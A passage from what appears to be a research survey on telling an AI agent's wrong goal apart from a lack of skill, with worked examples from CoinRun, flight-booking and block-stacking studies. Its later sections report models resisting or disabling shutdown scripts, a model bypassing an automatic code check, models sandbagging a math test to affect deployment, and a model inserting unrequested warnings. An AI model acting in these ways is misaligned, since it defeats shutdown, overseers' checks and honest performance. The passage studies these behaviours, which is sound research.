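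Their own solution is to let utility depend on the environment's states and not on the actions. This works only if the states don't record the actions. In the corridor, the sequence of cells reveals every move, so a utility function over the whole sequence can still reward the exact walk. The alternative is to penalize complicated goals. In the general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues make a goal less probable the longer its description is. They noticed that this may not be enough if every device can be redescribed as an agent, and that everything may then look like an agent. For that case they suggest a heavier penalty on goals. The observer decides how heavy it should be.

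In the CliffWorld experiments, MacDermott and colleagues tested a flexible goal class by using a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy. With the four-square goal region, the function it found scored about 35, while the reward the policy was optimal for scored 18.9. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its path better. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was built to pursue.

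Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that this problem of how specifically to describe a goal has no general solution. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Any goal can be made more specific by adding a condition, and it is hard to say in general whether an agent has the original goal or the more specific one. Langosco and colleagues settled this in the 20 by 20 grid by making each goal a single cell, but nobody has defined a comparable set of goals for CoinRun. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system and can't be considered objective.

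That conclusion is stronger than their examples require. A score can depend on the choice of goal class and still reflect a fact about the system, just as the mouse that always goes right does ignore the cheese. Orseau and colleagues had already described their probability as subjective because it incorporates the observer's background knowledge and biases. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. A diagnosis of goal misgeneralization should therefore list the goals the observer considered.

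Even with an agreed list, behavior identifies an agent's goal only under strong conditions. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can identify the goal in principle if the observer can see everything and design the test environments, and if the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The last two conditions would also rule out capability misgeneralization from the start.

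### Adding beliefs

In the experiments so far, the observer computes the best moves from the real layout of the grid, which assumes that the agent knows the layout too. A policy that pursued the goal but believed it was still in its usual cell would take the same paths as the misgeneralizing policy and get the same score of 14.1. The observer would conclude that it was pursuing the old cell. To consider a mistaken belief as an explanation, the observer has to infer beliefs as well.

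Frank Ramsey faced a version of this problem in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926. He wanted to measure how strongly people believe things by the bets they prefer, but those preferences also depend on how much they want the prizes. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes this as the problem of separating the contributions of beliefs and desires to a choice. Ramsey started with a proposition p that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B, but is indifferent between "A if p, B otherwise" and "B if p, A otherwise". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain, her degree of belief in p must then be one half. If it were higher, she would prefer the first bet, and if it were lower, the second.

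This determines how strongly she holds one belief without measuring how much she wants either prize. Ramsey could then use p to put her desires on a scale, and use that scale to measure her other beliefs. He separates belief from desire by assuming that she is competent, in the sense that she always chooses the bet with the higher expected value. He also needs a subject who can consider any bet he offers.

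Later researchers used movement instead of bets. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that jointly infers what someone believes, wants and perceives from how they move. This approach, often called Bayesian theory of mind, identifies which combinations of mental states would make the person's actions reasonable.

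The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also infers how people are irrational. It describes each person by their beliefs, the utility they assign to each outcome, their level of random error and possibly a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and it calculates how probable each combination of these is given the person's path. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. A model that allowed only for random error would treat her path as noise. Evans and colleagues' model can explain her path by inferring that she preferred the cafe, did not foresee the temptation and gave in to it.

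A model that allows for temptation can infer that people prefer what they choose less often. Evans and colleagues gave such a model three walks by the same person, who chose a donut store twice and the vegetarian cafe once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as random error. The two models inferred different goals from the same behavior because they allowed for different kinds of incompetence.

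In another example, Beth takes a long route to the cafe that avoids the donut store but also leads toward a noodle shop. The noodle shop is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knows this. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may want noodles and believe that the shop is open. The model allows for both explanations. If Beth thinks the shop is open, her route suggests that she likes noodles, but if she knows it is closed, her route is no evidence about noodles either way.

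The same happens in the corridor once the observer considers beliefs. Let the agent want either the coin or cell 5, and let it believe either that the coin is in cell 1, where it now is, or that it is still in cell 5. Suppose that all four combinations are equally probable beforehand and that agents err less than half the time. After the agent has walked right twice, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

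| Explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| It wants cell 5, whatever it believes about the coin | 64% |
| It wants the coin and believes the coin is in cell 5 | 32% |
| It wants the coin, knows where it is and steers badly | 4.5% |

In a longer corridor, each further step to the right would make bad steering less probable. It would not change the two-to-one ratio between the first two explanations, because both predict every step equally well. That ratio depends only on the probabilities the observer started with. An observer who thinks the agent probably has an outdated belief, given that the coin never moved in training, would favor the second explanation however far the agent walked to the right. Inferring goal and skill together can therefore distinguish an unintended goal from clumsiness, but not from a false belief that leads to the same actions.

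Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, found that inferring simulated pedestrians' beliefs made little difference to predicting where they would go. The pedestrians choose among 24 places, such as places to eat or study. Each has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The researchers trained a neural network to infer these preferences and beliefs from past walks and to use them, along with the start of the current walk, to predict the destination. Halfway through a walk, it picked the right place about 36% of the time. The accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when they removed the part that infers beliefs, but it got much worse when they removed the part that infers preferences.

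Doering and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, in which pedestrians wrongly believed at most five of the 24 places to be closed, so false beliefs had only a small effect on where they went. When the researchers edited the inferred beliefs so that a pedestrian's actual destination seemed closed, the probability the network gave that destination fell by only about two percentage points. Editing the preferences changed the prediction by 14 to 34 points. False beliefs could matter much more under a shift that experimenters chose to break what an agent had learned.

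The network also learned from the simulated pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which the simulation supplied. Doering and colleagues write that any finite stretch of behavior fits many combinations of mental states, and they do not claim that behavior alone would have revealed the pedestrians' beliefs and preferences. Nobody has a comparable record of a trained agent's true beliefs to learn from.

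Their network compares the places a pedestrian usually visits with the places they have visited recently, which is a kind of evidence that could be useful elsewhere. Someone who often went to a cafe and has stopped going may believe that it has closed. The inference works because the pedestrians' preferences stay the same while their beliefs vary, so a change in behavior suggests a change in belief. The CoinRun agent provides no such contrast, because it ran to the right in training and still runs to the right when the coin has moved.

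## Measuring capability separately from the goal

An observer who infers an agent's goal and skills together still has to assume something about how agents make mistakes. Measuring the agent's skills separately could replace that assumption with evidence. It would also help test whether the agent meets Shah and colleagues' condition that it be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

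Shah and colleagues propose calling a model capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well, and can do so quickly compared with how long the model would take to learn the task from scratch. The tuning might be a reworded prompt or a little extra training.

### Three weights

Shah and colleagues work this out for the toy assistant that books flights for Alice, which scores each flight by a weighted sum of price, stops and night flying. Alice's preferences correspond to the weights −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learned 1, −5 and 2. In one of the two choices it learned from, the flights score as follows, with prices in the example's own units:

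| Flight | Price | Stops | At night? | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights | Score with weights 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one Alice took | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 | 7 |
| A cheaper one | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 | 4 |
| A daytime one | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 | 8 |

The flight Alice took is the best option under both her weights and the learned weights. The two sets of weights also agree on the other choice, so they fit the training data equally well.

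For this assistant, Shah and colleagues take quick tuning to mean changing the weights directly. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, it books the most expensive flight, so it is capable of doing that. With Alice's weights, it books what she wants, so it is also capable of the intended goal, and its bad bookings count as goal misgeneralization. It is not capable of minimizing the number of daytime flights, because none of its three weights applies to that number. Doing so would require adding a fourth quantity.

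Capability and goal are separate here. The capability consists of the three quantities the assistant can take into account and its rule of booking the highest-scoring option, while the goal consists of the weights. An observer can therefore find out what the assistant could do without interpreting its bookings.

However, the comparison with learning from scratch doesn't help in this example, because a new assistant with all its weights at zero is as easy to set to Alice's weights as the trained one. The new assistant would therefore count as capable before it had learned anything. This is correct for this assistant, because its designers built in all of its skill. But a neural network gets its skills from training, so further training might supply a skill it lacked.

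### How quick is quick

Shah and colleagues adapted their test from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper about Codex, a language model that writes code. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could have, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Judging what Codex could have written requires a definition of capability. The paper defines a model as capable of a task if people can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than it was first trained on, or by operating on the network directly. The technique must draw on capabilities already latent in the model "rather than adding new capabilities", which assumes we can already tell whether a technique reveals a capability or adds one.

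In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) think that the difference between bringing out an existing ability and training in a new one is a matter of degree. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so on their view it produces a second model, and testing the second model does not directly test the first. Fine-tuning is also the same kind of process as training a new network from the old one's parameters. If fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, they accept the second model's success as indirect evidence that the first already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

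Another way to measure the tuning is by how much information the model takes from it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the problem that a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score before tuning. Their measure uses a model's surprise at a correct answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. With base-2 logarithms, the surprise is in bits. For n training examples, the excess description length (EDL) is:

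EDL = total surprise at the n answers, each taken before the model trains on it − n × average surprise of the final model at new answers

Suppose two models are tuned on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both begin by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer. The first starts answering every question correctly and with certainty after 5 questions, so its EDL is 5 bits. The second guesses for 600 questions before it does the same, so its EDL is 600 bits. The two models' scores match both before and after tuning, but the tuning probably revealed a skill the first already had and taught the second a new one. If the answers were random, a model could memorize all of them and still be guessing on new questions. Its EDL would be about zero because it learned nothing that generalizes.

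In experiments on language models, *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of a pretrained model's performance gap. Changes this small seem more likely to select which existing skills the model uses than to contain a complicated skill themselves.

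There is still no threshold amount of tuning that separates revealing an existing skill from creating a new one. Donoway and colleagues also note that their measure, EDL, depends on the training method, and that anything a model learns about rare inputs adds little to it. In cases of goal misgeneralization, the disputed skill may be needed only in unusual situations. If the tuning data contained few such situations, a model could learn the skill from scratch and its EDL would still be low.

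### Two percent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues got better results when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. This looks like the result of a tuning test, which might suggest that the original agent needed only a small adjustment to collect coins and so had the ability all along.

But Langosco and colleagues trained the improved agents on the mixture of levels from the start rather than training the original agent further, so the result doesn't show what the original agent could do. The small share of levels with a randomly placed coin could also still amount to a lot of training. If these agents trained for 200 million time steps, as the original did, and all levels took about equally long, they spent about 4 million steps on those levels.

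A proper test would continue the original agent's training on levels with randomly placed coins and count the steps until it collected them reliably. That number would be better compared with the steps needed by an agent that had learned to reach the end of levels in which the coin was invisible. That agent could run and jump but would never have seen a coin, so if the original agent needed far fewer steps, it probably could already recognize coins. The comparison suggested by the definition, with a new network, is too generous because the original agent can already run and jump. It would be quicker than a new network even if it had to learn from nothing what a coin looks like away from the wall.

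### Skills that serve many goals

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* also allows an observer to infer one capability from another. If a model can do a task that is known to require a certain skill, then the model has that skill. In CoinRun, an agent that reaches the far wall must be able to dodge obstacles, which also helps it reach the coin.

An observer can credit the agent with this skill without deciding which of the two goals it has, but still needs a list of candidate goals. A CoinRun level ends when the character dies, so an agent whose goal was to end levels quickly should jump into the nearest saw. If that goal is on the list, dodging saws is no longer a skill that helps with every candidate goal.

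Skills of this kind can show that an agent has not broken down in general. An agent that correctly times its jumps over obstacles it has never met can evidently see them and control its movements. This rules out the sort of failure that Shah and colleagues produced by turning an agent's view upside down. If a skill is equally useful for reaching the coin and the wall, an observer can credit the agent with it before identifying the agent's goal, but for the same reason, seeing the agent use it is no evidence for either goal.

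It also doesn't show that the agent has the skills that only the intended goal requires. To collect a coin in the middle of a level, the agent has to notice it there, and sometimes stop or turn back for it. An agent heading for the wall never needs to do any of this. In some of the examples from Shah and colleagues, the agent does show most of the skills the intended goal requires. The agent that collects too many shields also collects apples and dodges monsters during the test, which is most of what its designers wanted. But the capabilities listed for InstructGPT, the language model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store, are answering questions and grammar. Its designers also wanted it to treat harmful questions differently from innocent ones, and neither capability shows that it could tell them apart.

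The Codex paper calls a model misaligned for giving one output when the user wanted another only if the model can give the preferred output. As a separate requirement, the model must also be able to tell when the user wants each output. Shah and colleagues' condition presumably covers this ability too, since the model needs it for the intended goal, but their lists of retained capabilities don't mention it.

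### Stacking blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure the necessary skills one at a time without altering the model. They set it small tasks that each need one skill, calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used all of these skills fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. They call the result goal-directedness, meaning the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal:

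GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return possible with the model's capabilities − random return)

Each return is an average over many attempts. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities and 0 if it does no better than random choice. A score above 1 would mean that the experimenters had underestimated its capabilities. An unskilled agent can score 1 on this measure by making full use of the capabilities it has, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness tends to give such an agent a low score.

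Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle the case of a stone that supposedly craves cheese, because the stone's capabilities are so limited. If the stone can only stay where it is, however, its actual, random and best possible returns are equal, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. This seems reasonable, since a stone has no capabilities to use or neglect.

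The models acted in a simulated world of blocks by writing commands. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimeters high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In the Information Gathering task, the model had three, four or five blocks and had to build the highest tower it could from two of them. This requires estimating heights, so a separate task asked the model only to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors on that task and used them to simulate tower building. For each simulated tower, they added an error drawn from this record to each block's true height, then stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They averaged the results of 10,000 simulated towers to estimate the model's best possible return.

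Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15.0 centimeters on average and the two tallest make one of 17.0. The simulation predicts 16.8 for a model whose real towers average 16.2. The model's score is (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0), or 0.67. The calculation does not use the perfect tower of 17.0, so the score does not penalize the model for errors it could not avoid.

In the Cognitive Effort task, the model gets the blocks' heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. Separate tasks test whether it can think of the possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best one. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones and 20% of the replies it gets include an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. A Combined task also requires the model to measure the blocks.

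Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times. The newest models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies, so they were difficult to test systematically. All eight models are now several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones, so the scores are mainly useful for judging the method.

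Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and output a comment that it should probably take more measurements. It then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

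The scores differed from plain performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers about as well in this larger task as in the separate tower-building task. The two GPT-4 models scored lower because they built towers almost perfectly in the separate task but did no better than the others on the larger one. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, as one would expect if the score measures a stable property of each model.

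A long transcript can make a language model perform worse, which might have explained the drop on larger tasks. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in Information Gathering, but they remained well below the prediction.

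### Whether the models tried at the subtasks

The method treats a model's score on a subtask as a measure of what it can do, which is correct only if the model was trying. Everitt and colleagues recognize the problem and explicitly assume that small subtasks require less goal-directedness than longer tasks composed of them. They find this intuitively plausible and argue that their results support it. If it were false, they say, the models would have scored as fully goal-directed, or transcript length would have explained the difference.

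That argument shows that the models used less of their capability in the larger tasks than in the subtasks, but not that they used all of it in the subtasks. In a published transcript of the height task, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, averaged the readings and submitted 9.26 centimeters, when the true height was 9.46. There was no limit on measurements, and the readings had a standard deviation of about 0.95 centimeters. An average of three readings has a typical error of about 0.55 centimeters, while an average of 25 would have reduced it to 0.19. The model's errors on this task therefore depend partly on how many measurements it chose to take.

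Everitt and colleagues use the number of measurements a model takes in this same task as an alternative indicator of goal-directedness, because the model can stop at any point and each measurement helps less than the last. If this indicator is valid, their estimate of the model's capability already includes some of its goal-directedness.

However, holding back on a subtask can only make a model's score too high, because it leads the experimenters to underestimate the model's capabilities. In the example above, if careful measuring had raised the predicted tower from 16.8 to 16.95 centimeters, the score would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.62. A model that was equally careless on the subtasks and the full task could score 1. Lack of effort on subtasks therefore doesn't undermine the finding that most models fell short, but it does make a score of 1 hard to interpret. Encouraging the models on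 the subtasks as well would be a simple check, since smaller errors would show that they had been holding back.

A low score also has other possible explanations. A model may have every separate skill but not see how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues found from the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right idea, although on three of the four tasks all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short or finishing promptly, because developers trained it to do so. Such a model would have good reason to measure each block only once. The score can show that a model is neglecting the goal it was given, but not which other goal, if any, it is pursuing.

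The method also requires an agent that accepts tasks. A language model can read an instruction to estimate the height of a block, but the CoinRun agent takes no instructions. Experimenters could put it in an empty level with a coin in the middle to test whether it can reach the coin. If it ran past, they would again have to ask whether it was unable to get the coin or lacked the goal of getting it.

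One way around this is to look inside the network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the closest later work, studies one language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moves through grids toward a goal square. The researchers used fully visible grids because, when parts were hidden, even the leading models backtracked needlessly, and it was hard to tell whether they lacked ability or goal-directedness. In the visible grids, the model still made more bad moves as the grids grew larger and more cluttered. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so some moves that are wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the model's own map.

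A similar probe might show whether the CoinRun agent's network represents a coin in the middle of a level, regardless of the agent's goal. A positive result would be good evidence that the agent can recognize a moved coin, although a network can contain information it cannot use.

### What an agent would do if it tried

The problem with the subtasks is an old one in philosophy. Many philosophers have analyzed abilities in terms of trying, a tradition that Harding and Sharadin trace to G. E. Moore in the 1910s. In the simplest version, someone is able to do a thing if they would do it if they tried. In Harding and Sharadin's adaptation to machine learning, a model is able to do a task if there are conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience and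 don't assume that the model has a will.

They include trying in the definition because a model can succeed by coincidence. In their example, Kevin correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries, but he is actually sorting them by condition, and all the forgeries happen to be in bad condition. His record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. The CoinRun agent's training record has the same problem if the agent was only heading for the wall. It collected the coin in level after level, but on this analysis that doesn't show that it could pursue coins.

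Harding and Sharadin test whether a model is trying to do a task by changing its input. If a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question will fail the first part of the test. The test doesn't require correct answers, so a model can count as trying to add even if it adds badly. This is an advantage over definitions that count whatever an agent does well as its goal.

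But a model might answer 58 to the original question, however it is worded, and 59 when 23 becomes 24. It would pass the test whether we describe it as trying to add the numbers and always getting a result one too high, or as trying to add the numbers and then add one, and always succeeding. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior doesn't always determine the best explanation, and think researchers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

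They measure an ability by discarding the outputs that are not attempts and scoring the rest. They leave open how to test for trying in agents trained by reinforcement learning, but the natural test in CoinRun is to move the coin. The agent then mostly keeps to its usual route, so most of its runs are not attempts to get the coin, and the procedure discards them. The levels that revealed the failure therefore give almost no evidence about whether the agent could have collected the coin.

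If we ignore successes by coincidence, an agent's success rate is the product of two numbers:

success rate = how often it tries × how often it succeeds when it tries

An agent that gets the coin in 10% of levels might try every time and usually fail, or try in one level out of ten and always succeed. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to sort ways of improving language models. Putting worked examples in a prompt can get a model to try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes its attempts more successful. The same distinction applies to tuning, which reveals a skill if it makes the agent try more often, and creates or improves one if it makes the attempts succeed more often. Scores from before and after tuning measure only the product of how often the agent tries and how often its attempts succeed, so they cannot separate the two effects.

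Philosophers have known since the 1960s that the simple analysis fails for someone who is unable to try. Harding and Sharadin imagine a language model trained so that no prompt can get it to try to write hate speech. We would probably say it had lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. An agent that never tries to get the coin raises the same difficulty.

Harding and Sharadin mention a repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, on which someone is able to do a thing if some action is practically available to them and they would typically do the thing if they tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. The CoinRun agent jumping at the far wall would have to go back left to fetch the coin. If its network gives almost no probability to going left, then by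 this standard the agent is unable to fetch the coin, and the failure is one of capability. But an agent that could easily go back for the coin and did not have the coin as its goal would also give almost no probability to going left.

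## Testing rival explanations by changing the situation

An experimenter can test rival explanations of an agent's behavior by putting the agent in a situation where they predict different actions. In the five-cell corridor, the agent walked right to cell 5 although the coin had moved to cell 1. Suppose the experimenter adds cells 6 and 7 on the right and allows ten moves. An agent that wants to be in cell 5 should stay close to it, while one that wants to go as far right as possible should end up in cell 7. An agent that wants the coin and believes it is in cell 5 should find nothing there and start looking elsewhere.

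The prediction about the mistaken agent is the weakest, because it assumes that the agent can notice the missing coin and turn left. If the agent does turn back and search, it very probably wanted the coin all along. If it stays near cell 5, it may want cell 5, or it may want the coin and be unable to search for it. A test like this can therefore rule out a wrong goal more easily than it can establish one.

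### Three changes to the games

In ordinary CoinRun levels, a solid wall stops the agent at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal is to reach the wall behaves like one whose goal is to move right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by building levels with a wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. If its goal had been to be at the wall, it should have stayed there or come back.

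This result favors one unintended goal over another. It doesn't help decide between a wrong goal and a false belief, since an agent that wanted reward and expected to find it somewhere to the right would also have gone through the wall. A policy that had only learned to press "right" whatever it saw would have done the same.

The same experiment does provide some evidence about belief, from the agent's critic. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. In 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical level with a passable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

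Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned the goal of moving right, while the critic learned a different goal, reaching the wall. But the critic's output is a prediction of reward, so one could equally call it a false belief that the wall brings reward. An interpreter might attribute a similar belief to the agent after considering its training. If the agent does believe this, it doesn't act on the belief, because it leaves the place where the critic predicts the most reward. And since the actor doesn't use the critic's output when choosing a move, the prediction may not count as the agent's belief.

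In their second experiment, they trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random location in a maze, then gave it mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there), so it was following color more than shape. Because both objects were in random places, a preference for some part of the maze can't explain the result.

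Again, the experiment separates two goals. Both fit the training reward perfectly, so Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems. A false belief could also explain the result, because a mouse that wanted the line but recognized lines by their color would mistake the gem for one. The other 11% of choices are ambiguous too. The mouse may always want yellow things and sometimes make mistakes, or it may be slightly attracted to lines. Putting the red line in a maze by itself would help, since a mouse that ran straight to it could evidently recognize the shape without the color.

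Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, which hardly changed their agent's average reward over 1,000 episodes. This comparison distinguishes an agent that sometimes heads for the coin from one that only runs into it by accident. It doesn't test for a false belief, because it removes information the agent wasn't using.

To test whether an agent has a false belief, an experimenter has to supply the information it may be missing and see whether its behavior changes. Experimenters can tell a language model almost anything, but they have no way to explain to the CoinRun agent that the reward comes from the coin.

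### Shutdown and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. One explanation was that the models wanted to keep running. In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested this explanation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The model had to fetch a series of math problems with a command and then submit all its answers. When it fetched the third problem, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut it down, which would prevent it from submitting its answers.

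They ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as complying only if it used the command immediately:

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instructions about shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions to allow a shutdown if a warning comes | 84% |
| Instructions that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
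| Original instructions, but the shutdown request comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates resistance because the strict criterion counted a model as resisting if it tried to submit its answers early. But some of the 16% that failed in the second version did try to disable or rename the shutdown script.

The last version separates wanting to keep running from wanting to finish the problems. After finishing them, a model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist as before, while a model that wanted to finish them would have none. The third version tests whether the model wanted to do what the user asked but had misjudged which instruction mattered more. If so, stating the order of priority should correct the mistake, and it did. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 samples of each of the last three versions. The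 CoinRun experiments could not provide this kind of evidence.

This is still not quite a clean test of belief. An instruction can give a model a new goal as well as information about what the user wants, so the third version may have replaced the goal instead of correcting a belief. The clearer instructions also told the model to keep using the command, because it had sometimes issued no command at all, thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come from this addition.

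One commenter on the study objected that a model might recognize that staying on is useful for its task but consider this less important than an explicit instruction. Such a model would also comply in every version with clear priorities. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could exist, and say only that this environment gives little evidence of one. Another commenter thought the instructions in the second version were already clear, and compared them to telling someone to take a math quiz and to let anyone who comes for their pen take it. A person told this wouldn't hide the pen. One of the investigators replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because players who hear that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it safely.

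The model's written reasoning gives this comparison some support. In the first version, the reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant episodes included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The second version had fewer non-compliant episodes, and 89% of them included this speculation.

Palisade tried clearer wording too, including a statement that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that this reduced resistance but did not end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than their own prompts. An experimenter who had tried only Palisade's wording could have concluded that some resistance persists despite clear instructions and therefore has a deeper cause.

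### Diagnosing language models in 2026

Several groups have since turned this kind of investigation into a method. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post, calls the method model forensics and distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. A harmful action is misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realize it was causing harm. This differs from the distinction between goal and capability misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent could have the wrong goal and still only be making a mistake, because it knows nothing about its designers' intentions.

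In one of the post's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had to save a small change to a code library. An automatic check blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. The model could either fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

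The investigators tested two explanations. If the model was avoiding work, it should get around the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it mistakenly believed it was not supposed to fix the errors, it should sometimes give the same advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The third-person question measures the belief separately from the action the belief is supposed to explain.

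A lack of skill would also predict fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors. But the model fixed all the errors in some other runs, so it was able to do so. The investigators also looked for signs that it knew the user would disapprove, by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not favor showing the reviewer less after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that the model might have suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or been unwilling to cover up its cheating.

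*Why Did My Model Do That*, another post from 2026, describes a case with more possible motives. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company, and came across a legal file showing that the company's main client used its product for the surveillance of ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. Replacing the file with mundane content reduced this to 0%, so the surveillance was the trigger. The investigators then removed possible reasons one at a time:

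- Removing the ethical content reduced the rate from 65% to 35%.
- Removing the legal concerns, the risk to investors or similar reasons reduced it by about 10 percentage points each.
- Removing several of the main reasons together reduced it to about 3%.

Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it reduced the rate from 18% to 13% once other reasons were gone. An experimenter who tested each factor separately would have concluded that the country did not matter. The recipient had a large effect, with the model warning the company's board in 88% of runs, a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. A model whose only goal was to expose abuses should have been at least as willing to warn the regulator as the board. The results suggest that the model had mixed motives and that there is no single goal by which to judge how well it was doing.

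The investigators rarely have a known right answer to check their conclusions against. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper that studies six such environments, instead requires that independent experiments agree. Even then, investigators can disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Why Did My Model Do That* describes models that deliberately did badly on a math test after reading that high scores would affect their deployment. The post attributed this to confusion about what the user wanted, both in DeepSeek's R1 and in OpenAI's o3. A commenter strongly disagreed about o3, citing more detailed experiments that had varied the consequences of a high score. Real incidents are even harder to explain. For example, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models.

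### Changing one belief at a time

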